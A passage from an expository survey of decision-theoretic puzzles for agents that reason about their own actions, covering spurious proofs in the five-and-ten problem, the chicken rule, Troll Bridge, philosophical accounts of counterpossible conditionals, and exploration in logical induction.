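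Benson-Tilsen proves a theorem that gives the agent's action from the true payoffs and the first payoff it tests for each action. For the two bills, with possible payoffs of 0, 5 and 10 and ties going to the ten, it gives:

| First payoff tested for the ten | First payoff tested for the five | The agent takes |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 or 10 | five |
| 0 | 0 | ten |
| 5 or 10 | any | ten |

An agent that takes the ten may still have reasoned badly. If it tests 0 first for both bills, it proves that it won't take the five and stores a payoff of 0 for that bill. It then makes the right choice for a spurious reason, and it would make the wrong choice if ties went to the five.

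An agent can also choose a worse action after checking that a proof is valid. In *An example of self-fulfilling spurious proofs in UDT*, a separate program, Q, gives the agent a proof. The agent checks it and acts on it only if it is valid and shows one action to be best. Action 1 yields 5 and any other action yields 10. Q searches for a proof of "if the agent takes action 1 it gets 5, and if it doesn't it gets at most 5". If Q finds one, the agent takes action 1, which makes the statement true. Löb's theorem then implies that Q finds such a proof, so the agent gets 5 instead of 10.

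The agent can also find such a proof by accident. Suppose U performs a long calculation before it pays the 10. A genuine proof that the other action pays 10 has to follow that calculation, but the spurious proof can skip it by showing that the agent never takes that action. A search that tries short proofs first may therefore find the spurious one first.

### Taking any action one has proved one will not take

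Vladimir Nesov proposed a remedy, which Benson-Tilsen describes. Before comparing payoffs, the agent checks for each action a whether PA proves "A() ≠ a". If so, the agent immediately takes a. People who work on these agents call this "playing chicken with the universe", or the chicken rule.

Suppose PA is sound, meaning that it proves only true statements. If PA proved that the agent won't take the ten, the agent would take it, and PA would have proved something false. So there is no such proof. The same argument applies to the five, so the rule never triggers.

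This blocks the spurious proof. PA proves "if A() = 10 then U() = 10" from the text of U alone. If PA also proved "if A() = 10 then U() = 0", it would prove that the agent doesn't take the ten, which we have just seen it can't. The agent therefore finds only the true payoffs, 5 and 10, and takes the ten. The same holds whenever the payoff depends only on the action and PA can derive it from the text of U.

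Benson-Tilsen also shows that if an agent of his kind knows the possible payoffs but not which action leads to which, the only search order that guarantees the best result tests the highest possible payoff first for every action. This order works like the rule because a proof that the agent won't take some action would make the highest payoff provable for that action, and the agent would then take it even though PA had ruled it out.

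The rule needs an oracle, which no real program has. Another drawback is that it prevents the agent from knowing what it will do. Benson-Tilsen also considers it unclear whether an agent that could rewrite its own program would keep the rule. In a version for agents that use probabilities, the agent could take any action to which it assigns probability zero, but in one framework this may only raise the action's probability to an infinitely small value.

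Doubt about its own hardware keeps an agent from being certain of its action, but doesn't reliably solve the problem. *Embedded Agency* points out that an agent that is 95% sure it faces the five-and-ten problem can still go through the usual argument within that 95%. Doubt can also make the imagined action look worse. If the agent would go right only after a cosmic ray had damaged its circuits, it will expect going right to come with the other effects of the damage, and may always go left for that reason alone.

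### Troll Bridge

Abram Demski's Troll Bridge is a problem in which the rule itself leads the agent astray. He credits the underlying results to Sam Eisenstat. An agent can cross a bridge or stay where it is. A troll blows up the bridge if the agent crosses for a bad reason, which here means that the agent crosses and PA is inconsistent:

| What happens | Payoff |
|---|---|
| The agent crosses and PA is consistent | 10 |
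| The agent crosses and PA is inconsistent | −10 |
| The agent stays | 0 |

Suppose the agent follows the chicken rule, checking first for a proof that it doesn't cross. If the rule doesn't apply, it takes the action with the highest payoff it can prove, and it stays if there is a tie or it can prove nothing about crossing. Let C be the statement "if the agent crosses, the payoff is −10". The agent can prove C in PA:

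1. Suppose C is provable, and suppose the agent crosses.
2. By its program, it crosses either because of the chicken rule or because it proved that crossing pays 10.
3. If it proved that crossing pays 10, then PA proves that crossing pays both 10 and −10. PA therefore proves that the agent doesn't cross, and the chicken rule applies before the agent compares any payoffs.
4. So in either case the chicken rule made it cross, which means that PA proves that the agent doesn't cross. PA can also prove that the rule then makes the agent cross. PA is therefore inconsistent.
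5. The troll blows up the bridge, and the payoff is −10.
6. So if C is provable, C is true.
7. By Löb's theorem, C is provable.

The agent can also prove that staying has utility 0, so it stays. If PA is consistent, as nearly all mathematicians believe, the bridge would have held.

The chicken rule ensures that "the agent crosses" doesn't contradict PA's axioms. But it lets the agent cross only if PA has proved that it won't. The agent therefore evaluates crossing by imagining a world in which PA has proved something false. This does no harm in the five-and-ten problem, because the payoff depends only on which bill the agent takes. The troll also considers why the agent crossed, so the imagined false proof determines the payoff.

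*A Counterexample to an Informal Conjecture on Proof Length and Logical Counterfactuals* gives an earlier version of the problem without a troll. Action 1 pays 10 if PA is consistent and 0 if not, and action 2 pays 5. The agent takes action 1 only if it can prove that action 1 pays 10, but it ends up with a proof that action 1 pays 0. The paper's analysis attributes the mistake to a step that reasons backwards from the action to the proof search that caused it. The step is logically valid, but it treats the action as evidence about its causes. In a causal graph, an intervention would cut the arrow from the proof search to the action, so taking action 1 would imply nothing about PA.

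The agent has some reason not to cross if it notices that it would cross only after proving that crossing is safe. Crossing is safe only if PA is consistent, and a system like PA that proves its own consistency is inconsistent. Demski accepts that an agent that relies on proof alone can't be expected to cross, because it can't prove that PA is consistent. He objects to its certainty that the bridge would blow up, as if crossing could make arithmetic inconsistent. He compares the agent to a chess player who rejects a move because only a madman would play it, when the player should first work out what the move leads to.

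The defence is weaker for an agent that uses probabilities and could weigh the risk. In Demski's second version, the agent crosses if it assigns probability zero to crossing, and otherwise takes the action with the higher expected payoff. The troll blows up the bridge only if the agent crosses because of the zero-probability rule. If the agent could prove that crossing has a payoff of −10, it would never cross for the expected payoff, so it could cross only because of that rule and would get −10. By Löb's theorem, the agent can therefore prove that crossing has a payoff of −10. Its expected payoff for crossing is then −10, however unlikely it considers a failure of its own logic. It would still not cross if the explosion's payoff were only −0.000001 and the payoff for crossing safely were 10.

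Learning from experience doesn't reliably fix this. If the agent sometimes crosses at random and the troll punishes random crossings, a similar proof still works. Demski also reports that an agent based on logical induction, a way of assigning probabilities to unproved statements, may cross safely for a long time and then stop once it finds the proof.

A commenter objected that the argument depends on what the agent does when it has no proof. Demski replies that one can change the troll to punish whatever would count as a bad reason for an agent that acts differently in that case. This makes the problem look contrived, and he doesn't claim such trolls are common. The problem is still a fair counterexample to a rule meant to make an agent's suppositions about its own actions reliable.

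### A program that does the opposite of what it predicts

The chicken rule makes an agent do the opposite of what PA proves about it. A program that does the opposite of what is true about it can't exist. Suppose predict is a program that always halts and correctly returns the output of any program that halts. Let D be:

```
D():
    p = predict("D")
    if p = pass: return valley
    otherwise:   return pass
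```

D halts because predict does, so the prediction p should equal D's output:

| Prediction | D returns | Prediction correct? |
|---|---|---|
| pass | valley | no |
| valley | pass | no |

The equations p = D() and D() = the opposite of p have no solution, so no values for the prediction and the output are consistent with both programs. Some part of the description must therefore be wrong. If predict works by running D, then D calls predict, which runs D again, and neither ever halts. If predict stops after a time limit, it has to return a guess, and D then outputs the opposite, which makes the guess wrong.

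The chicken rule avoids contradiction because a statement can be true without being provable. PA can consistently have no proof of what the agent won't do, in which case the agent has nothing to contradict. D can't avoid contradiction this way, because predict has to return one of the two routes.

*Embedded Agency* draws the same conclusion about an agent that does the opposite of any prediction it hears. A predictor must either be wrong sometimes or withhold its prediction from the agent. The paper compares this to mapping a road while the builders can see the map and are determined to prove it wrong. An accurate map exists, but nobody can show it to the builders before they build the road.

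An evaluator can still ask what would have happened if D had taken the pass. Replacing D's output with "pass" removes one of the two equations. If the predictor foresees the route actually taken, it then predicts "pass" too, and the inconsistent model becomes consistent. But if the predictor works from D's original text, its equation is still impossible to satisfy.

### Expecting another program

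Jessica Taylor proposes that a different action requires different source code. She expects this to avoid the spurious proof without the chicken rule. When the agent considers taking the ten, it supposes that its code is some other program B. Line 5 of the spurious proof then fails, because "I take the ten" is no longer a false statement about A.

This is correct for the five-and-ten problem. If we replace A throughout U with a program that always returns 10, the payoff is 10, and if we use one that always returns 5, the payoff is 5. The agent can establish both results by running U with each replacement, and its own choice affects neither. The argument from Löb's theorem no longer applies, because the statements are no longer about the program that acts on them.

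However, the agent must not keep "my code is A" as a fixed premise, because it could then combine that premise with "A returns 5" and "I take the ten" to derive the contradiction again. Benson-Tilsen notes that an agent in his model could likewise search for proofs about other policies put in its place, which would evaluate them correctly when payoffs depend only on the action. He uses only statements about A itself because he wants to study agents that can recognise copies of themselves by logic.

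Taylor also doesn't claim to have solved Troll Bridge. Whether the troll is a problem depends on which program the agent imagines. If the agent imagines A with an added line that makes it cross just this once, it imagines crossing for a bad reason, which a troll could punish.

### Evaluating from outside and deciding from inside

The five-and-ten agent is easy to evaluate after it has taken the five. The evaluator replaces A with a program that returns 10, runs U and gets 10, so the agent lost $5. The evaluator can know that A returns 5, and even have the spurious proof, without contradiction, because the result is about a different program in A's place. *Embedded Agency* observes that anyone who states a decision problem and then tries different agents in it has already divided the world into an agent and a remainder with a place for the agent.

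An evaluator that reasons with conditionals about the original program loses this advantage. Soares and Fallenstein consider a program that always returns "Low", where the options High, Med and Low have payoffs of 3, 2 and 1. PA proves that the program doesn't return Med, so it also proves "if the program returns Med, the payoff is 3". An evaluator that looks for a proof of the highest payoff first may then name Med as the best option. An agent that runs the same search on itself avoids this mistake, because a proof that it won't take Med would lead it to take Med. The output of the program that always returns "Low" doesn't depend on the evaluator's proofs, so PA can prove what the program won't do.

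The agent faces a difficulty the evaluator doesn't, because the agent's conclusions affect what it does. In the spurious proof, "if P is provable, then P is true" holds only because the agent acts on proofs of P. The evaluator can't make a statement about the action true by proving it, because the action is already on record. The evaluator still has to avoid explosion, but can do so by editing the model.

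An agent could similarly try to edit a model of itself, treating its action as an input from outside. This gives the right answer for the two bills. But the agent then needs to know everywhere its decision has effects, including every copy of itself and every predictor that has read its code. Reasoning by proof was meant to let the agent discover this without being told.

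## Ways to reason from a false statement about a program

Editing a model requires deciding which facts to change. The alternative is to keep every known fact, add the false one, and reason by rules that limit what follows from a contradiction. A commenter on Taylor's proposal describes these as two schools of thought. Suppose we know that a vase broke and the floor is wet, and we ask whether the floor would be dry if the vase had not broken. We can delete "the vase broke" before adding its opposite, as Pearl's method does, or we can keep both statements and look for a system of reasoning that allows the contradiction.

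Logics in which a contradiction doesn't imply everything are called paraconsistent. Many of them reject the step from "P or Q" and "not P" to "Q", which the earlier proof that the van was late relied on, so two outputs for A no longer prove every unrelated statement. But we can still derive contradictory answers to the question we asked, whether the van was late. Suppose there was a storm on the pass that morning and no jam in the valley. The known fact that the van took the pass implies that it was late, and the supposition that it took the valley implies that it was on time.

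Editing gives a single answer, but that answer depends on which edit we make. To suppose that the van's run returned "valley", we have to drop the fact that the forecast was clear, the text of A, or the assumption that the computer ran the text correctly. If a depot copies the van's file and reads the same forecast, the crew clears the valley when we change the forecast or the text, but not when we suppose a fault in the van's computer. The commenter thinks this choice gives the designer freedom. He also notes that a tolerant system could make such edits itself before it starts to reason, so the two schools may differ mainly in outlook.

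### Whether every such conditional is true

In the standard account, due to the philosophers Robert Stalnaker and David Lewis, "if P were so, Q would be so" is true when Q holds in all the possible worlds most like ours in which P holds. The output of A's text for "clear" is a mathematical fact, so there is no possible world in which it returns "valley". No world can then make a conditional that begins "if A had returned 'valley'" false, so it counts as true whether it ends "the van would have been late" or "the van would have been on time".

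Williamson, in *Counterpossibles in Semantics and Metaphysics*, defends this result with an argument from how such conditionals get their truth values:

1. Whether "if P, then Q" is true depends only on which possible worlds make P true, and on which of those also make Q true.
2. If P is impossible, there are no such worlds, whatever Q is. All conditionals that begin with an impossible P therefore have the same truth value.
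3. "If P were so, P would be so" is always true.
4. So every conditional that begins with an impossible P is true.

The usual objection is an example from Daniel Nolan about the philosopher Thomas Hobbes. Nobody can construct a square with the same area as a given circle using only a ruler and compass. Most people would say that if Hobbes had secretly managed it, sick children in the mountains of South America would not have cared, and that it is false that they would have cared. Williamson attributes this reaction to a rule of thumb that can mislead us. On the standard account, "if P, then Q" and "if P, then not Q" can't both be true when P is possible, so it would be natural to expect the same when P is impossible.

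He also argues that trivially true conditionals can be informative. When someone we trust tells us that 2 + 2 would be 5 if Plato had been Socrates, we learn that Plato could not have been Socrates. Likewise, someone who has never run A could be told "if A returned 'valley', pass would equal valley" and learn that A doesn't return "valley".

This doesn't help an evaluator compare routes, because the comparison needs conditionals that are true of one outcome and false of the other. If Williamson is right about English conditionals, the evaluator has to put the question another way. One option is to replace the function in a model, and nothing in Williamson's argument counts against doing so.

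### Worlds where the impossible happens

Opponents of the standard account reject the first step of the argument and add impossible worlds. *Williamson on Counterpossibles* (Berto, French and colleagues, 2017) gives a simple version. The usual laws of logic hold at possible worlds. At an impossible world, the model assigns true or false to each sentence separately, so "P and Q" can be true there while P is false. For each supposition P, the model also lists which worlds are like ours apart from P. "If P, then Q" is true if Q holds in all the listed worlds.

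We can now include an impossible world in which A returns "valley" for a clear forecast and the van is on time. If this is the only world on the list, "if A had returned 'valley', the van would have been on time" is true, and the claim that it would have been late is false. But another model could instead include a world in which the van is late, and the theory gives no reason to prefer either model. A definite answer is therefore consistent, but the person who writes the list has to choose it.

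The theory also gives up a rule that evaluators need, which is that if certain things would be true if P were, then whatever follows logically from them would be true too. In classical logic every contradiction implies every other, so under this rule, if any contradiction were true, all of them would be. Berto and colleagues reject the rule because they don't think it would both rain and not rain if 2 both were and were not equal to 3. They keep it for possible suppositions by assuming that every possible world is closer to ours than any impossible one.

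To calculate the van's arrival, however, we need to infer "it was on time" from "it took the valley" and "there was no jam". An evaluator could require the impossible worlds to obey the equation for lateness but not the rules for running A. The calculation then works again, but the evaluator is choosing which facts to keep and which to drop, as in editing.

Berto and colleagues also deny that we can always swap two names for the same thing inside a conditional. Hesperus and Phosphorus are both names for Venus. They accept that if Hesperus had not been Phosphorus, Hesperus would not have been Phosphorus, but not that Phosphorus would then have differed from itself. The same question arises when the depot has its own program equivalent to A. "A's output for 'clear'" and "the output of the depot's program for 'clear'" both name the pass. If we could swap them freely, supposing that A returned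 "valley" would mean supposing that the depot's program did too, as in a function change. Without that rule, we have to choose separately what to suppose about each program's output.

Williamson objects that mathematicians use impossible suppositions in proofs by contradiction. They may argue that if there were a largest prime, some number would be both prime and composite, and conclude that there is no largest prime. Berto and colleagues reply that the last step, from "if P, then Q" and "not Q" to "not P", is still valid in their theory. Someone refuting "A returned 'valley'" wants to follow that supposition until it contradicts the program's text, while someone evaluating the valley wants to stop before then.

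### Adding an oracle

Mathematics has a field in which impossible suppositions have precise and differing consequences. Jenny (2018), in *Counterpossibles in Science*, takes his examples from the theory of which problems a program could solve if it could solve some other problem. No program can decide for every sentence of predicate logic whether it is logically valid. Nor can any program decide for every program whether it halts, or for every statement of arithmetic whether it is true. Yet mathematicians accept the first of these conditionals and reject the second:

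- If we could decide validity, we could decide halting.
- If we could decide validity, we could decide arithmetical truth.

We can make precise the false supposition that a program decides logical validity by giving programs an oracle that correctly answers whether any given sentence is valid. To find out whether a particular program halts, we write a logical sentence stating that its rules and starting state lead to a halt. This sentence is valid exactly when the program halts, so we need to ask the oracle only one question. Even with this oracle, no program can decide which sentences of arithmetic are true.

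Jenny builds a model in which each "world" is a collection of problems that count as decidable there. If a world contains some problems, it also contains every problem that a program could solve with oracles for them. The actual world contains only the problems that programs really can decide, and worlds that add less to it are closer. In the closest world where the validity problem is decidable, the halting problem is also decidable but arithmetical truth is not, which is what mathematicians say would follow.

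Unlike conditionals in formal logic, these conditionals can also become false when we add to the supposition. For example, it is true that if we could decide validity, we still couldn't decide arithmetical truth, but this becomes false if we also suppose that we could decide arithmetical truth.

Another way to make the supposition true would be to imagine a "Zeus machine", which takes half as long over each step as over the one before and so finishes infinitely many steps in a finite time. It could decide validity by listing every valid sentence and checking whether the one in question appeared. But it could also decide every other problem whose positive cases a program can list, including pairs of problems where an oracle for one is no help with the other. The Zeus machine therefore changes more than the supposition requires, whereas an oracle adds only one set of answers and what follows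 from them.

An oracle is in effect an infinite table, and we can treat A as a table too. We replace calls to A with lookups in a table that lists "valley" for both forecasts, and leave the rest of the system unchanged. The result is an ordinary program that we can run, and it implements a function change if we replace every call.

The comparison is limited because every entry in the oracle for validity is correct, and the only false assumption is that an algorithm could produce them all. But the table entry for a clear forecast is itself wrong about A, and an auditor that reads A's text will discover the error. Jenny's worlds differ only in which problems count as decidable, so A doesn't return "valley" in any of them. In his model, every conditional that begins with an outright contradiction is still trivially true.

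Jenny grants that one could restate these results without an impossible supposition, by asking what an algorithm could work out if it had complete information about which sentences are valid. But he argues that mathematicians rely on the impossible version to understand what they are studying. *The counterpossibles of science* critically examines his argument and similar ones from other fields. The restatement is more useful to an evaluator because it replaces an impossible supposition with a change of input.

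### Programs that test what would happen otherwise

Some programs have to evaluate their own alternatives while they run. Halpern and Moses (2003), in *Using Counterfactuals in Knowledge-Based Programming*, describe a sender that has to transmit one bit to a receiver. Suppose every message arrives after exactly five rounds. A sender that repeats the message until it gets an acknowledgement sends it ten times, while one that stops when it knows the bit has arrived sends it five times. The sender "knows" a statement if it is true in every run of the system that is consistent with the sender's current state.

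A single message is enough, but no program can follow an instruction to stop sending once the sender knows that the bit will eventually arrive. If the sender is about to send the bit, it knows that the bit will arrive, so it shouldn't send it. If it will never send the bit, it knows that the bit won't arrive, so it should.

Adding an ordinary "if" doesn't help. Suppose the sender's rule is to stay silent when it knows "if I don't send now, the bit will arrive". Whenever it is about to send, "I don't send now" is false, so the whole statement is true and the rule requires silence. The spurious proof in the five-and-ten problem also relies on the fact that an ordinary "if" statement is true whenever its condition is false.

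Halpern and Moses replace this "if" with a counterfactual. They enlarge the set of runs to include those of every possible program in the same setting, so it contains runs that the actual program never produces. To test what would happen if the sender stayed silent, they take the runs that match the current one up to now and in which the sender is silent in the next round, then returns to its program. All other agents follow their programs throughout.

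With the larger set, the sender no longer knows which program it is running. Halpern and Moses therefore rank the runs, giving rank 0 to those of the actual program and a higher rank to all others, which marks them as less likely. The sender believes whatever is true in the lowest-ranked runs that fit its state. They prove that, during runs of the actual program, these beliefs match what the sender knew in the smaller set. The sender now believes, rather than knows, that it follows this program, so it can suppose otherwise without contradiction.

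The sender now sends the bit unless it believes that the bit would arrive even if it didn't send this time. A program that sends only one message satisfies this rule. In the round when it sends that message, silence would mean that the bit never arrives, so the sender has to send. In every other round the bit will arrive anyway. The rule doesn't set a time for sending. A program that waits a thousand rounds also satisfies it, because until then the sender correctly believes that it will send the bit later.

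A program's ordinary runs don't determine the result of such a test. Halpern and Moses compare two programs that each send a bit. The first sends it if the time is 0, and the second sends it if it has sent no messages yet. Both send the bit once, in the first round. If something had prevented them from sending in that round, the first would never have sent the bit, and the second would have sent it in the next round. To evaluate a deviation, we need the program's instructions for states that it never reaches in ordinary runs.

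For the van, this method gives an output change, because the depot, as another agent, goes on following its own program.

### Probabilities for unfinished calculations

A false supposition about a program contradicts what we know only if we know that it is false. Someone who hasn't run program A can treat its output as uncertain, like the weather. *Counterpossibles (not only) for dispositionalists* argues that when conditionals with impossible suppositions aren't trivially true, we are reading them as statements about what we know. This suggests assigning probabilities to the possible results of a calculation.

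Logical induction, which Scott Garrabrant and colleagues introduced in 2016, uses an imaginary market to assign probabilities to statements. For each statement, traders can buy a contract that pays 1 if the statement is true, and the contract's price serves as the statement's probability. The traders are programs, and the method sets prices so that no efficient trader can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited loss. The price of a provable statement approaches 1, often long before anyone could find the proof. If 70% of programs of a certain kind return "pass", and no efficient method can predict which ones do, the price of "this one returns 'pass'" approaches 0.7.

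To evaluate the valley route, we can divide the probability that the van takes the valley and is late by the probability that it takes the valley. This works while the route is uncertain. But as market prices adjust to what A does, the second probability becomes tiny. If it is one in a million, the first can be anything from zero to one in a million, so the result can be anything from 0 to 1. An error of half a millionth in the first probability changes the result by 0.5. Experience doesn't correct the error, because the van never takes the valley under these conditions.

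Occasional random exploration keeps the probability from becoming too small. Suppose a random choice of road overrides A on 1% of mornings. Some vans then take the valley after a clear forecast, and without a depot, a quarter of them are late, so the estimate for the valley approaches the correct 0.25.

If the depot runs A without the override, the estimate from the explored mornings is still 0.25, so exploration measures the effect of an output change. If the depot shared the van's random numbers, it would explore too, and the estimate would be 0, the same as for a function change.

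*An environment for studying counterfactuals* raises the same difficulty for problems with a predictor that can't tell when the agent explores. In Newcomb's problem, such a predictor fills the closed box according to the agent's usual choice. Whatever it predicted, a random decision to take both boxes yields $1,000 more than a random decision to take only the closed box. An agent that learns from these cases will take both boxes, and once the predictor expects this, the agent gets only $1,000.

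One remedy is to make exploration depend on the output of an early stage of the logical inductor, when its probabilities are still rough. A good predictor can then predict when exploration will happen. But later stages of the inductor can predict it too, so when the agent isn't going to explore, they again assign the other action a negligible probability.

In the discussion of the proposal, one commenter calls exploration a hack, and another objects that the standard methods for choosing repeatedly among slot machines all rely on it. The reply is that exploring early in a repeated problem provides information for later rounds, while in a one-off decision it only serves to make a probability well defined. The first commenter would prefer a theory that uses the doubt an agent already has because it hasn't finished thinking and might still find a good argument for any option.

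### Matching explored cases with ordinary ones

*An environment for studying counterfactuals* turns this difficulty into a test for agents. The agent receives an observation and an accurate probability distribution over everything that can happen, including its own behaviour. It returns an estimate for each action, and the environment usually carries out the action with the highest estimate but sometimes picks one at random. The observation reveals whether the action will be picked at random. An agent can ignore the observation and calculate its estimates from the random cases, but this wastes information. If it uses the observation fully, it learns when its action won't be random, and in those cases some actions have probability zero.

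A follow-up post proposes an agent for a version of this test. The agent uses a reflective oracle, an imaginary device that answers questions about the output probabilities of programs, including programs that consult the oracle. The oracle may answer at random in borderline cases, which avoids a contradiction when a program does the opposite of what the oracle predicts it will do.

Suppose the roads are in one of two states, and the van's agent sees only a number on a screen. The number is 1 or 2 on ordinary mornings, 3 or 4 when a random choice sends the van over the pass, and 5 or 6 when a random choice sends it through the valley. Each pair has one number for each state. The agent knows how mornings with each number turn out, but not which numbers belong to the same state. If it sees 1 and wants to know how the pass would go, it has to decide whether to look at mornings with 3 or with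 4.

The agent considers every way of matching the numbers. For each matching, it works out the state from the number it sees, then ignores the number and averages over all mornings in that state on which the van took the road in question. Such mornings always exist because random choices don't depend on the state. The agent adopts the matching with the highest expected payoff, calculated before it sees any number.

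This does not necessarily favour matchings that overstate the payoff. Suppose a wrong matching implies that the pass is clear whenever the screen shows 1. The agent then takes the pass on those mornings and arrives late. Because the agent's probabilities accurately describe its own behaviour, they include these late arrivals, and the promised payoff falls.

The post proves that, on ordinary occasions, the estimate for the action taken is within 4·U_max·√ε of the true expected payoff with probability at least 1 − √ε, where ε is the probability of exploring and U_max is a bound on the size of the payoff. If the agent explores once in 10,000 times, the error is below 4% of U_max at least 99% of the time.

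A second theorem states that the agent gets the highest payoff possible with that amount of exploration. Its proof treats the estimate for the chosen action as exactly right, although the first theorem shows only that it is usually close. The argument therefore supports the weaker conclusion that the agent comes close to the best payoff when exploration is rare.

Neither theorem guarantees accurate estimates for actions the agent doesn't take. An agent can do well while badly underrating an option it was right to reject. This is a serious gap for counterfactual policy evaluation, which is about the actions not taken.

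The post also notes that its framework can't represent Troll Bridge, where the reason for crossing matters, because the payoff depends only on the action and the hidden state. If the framework were modified to represent it, the agent would be afraid to cross. The author suspects that exploring at every stage of a logical inductor would help, because a troll that punishes exploration at one stage would leave the previous stage unharmed. The author has not worked this out.

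The agent also fails at "counterfactual mugging", in which a predictor tosses a coin and asks the agent for money if it lands tails. If it lands heads, she pays out a much larger sum, but only if she predicts that the agent would have paid on tails. An agent that would pay does better on average, but this one refuses once it has seen tails. The author had not yet found a way to state the prisoner's dilemma between two copies of an agent in the framework, and had not yet extended the method to logical induction. For logical induction, the post suggests separate markets for counterfactuals, open only to traders barred from learning the market's price for the action in question.
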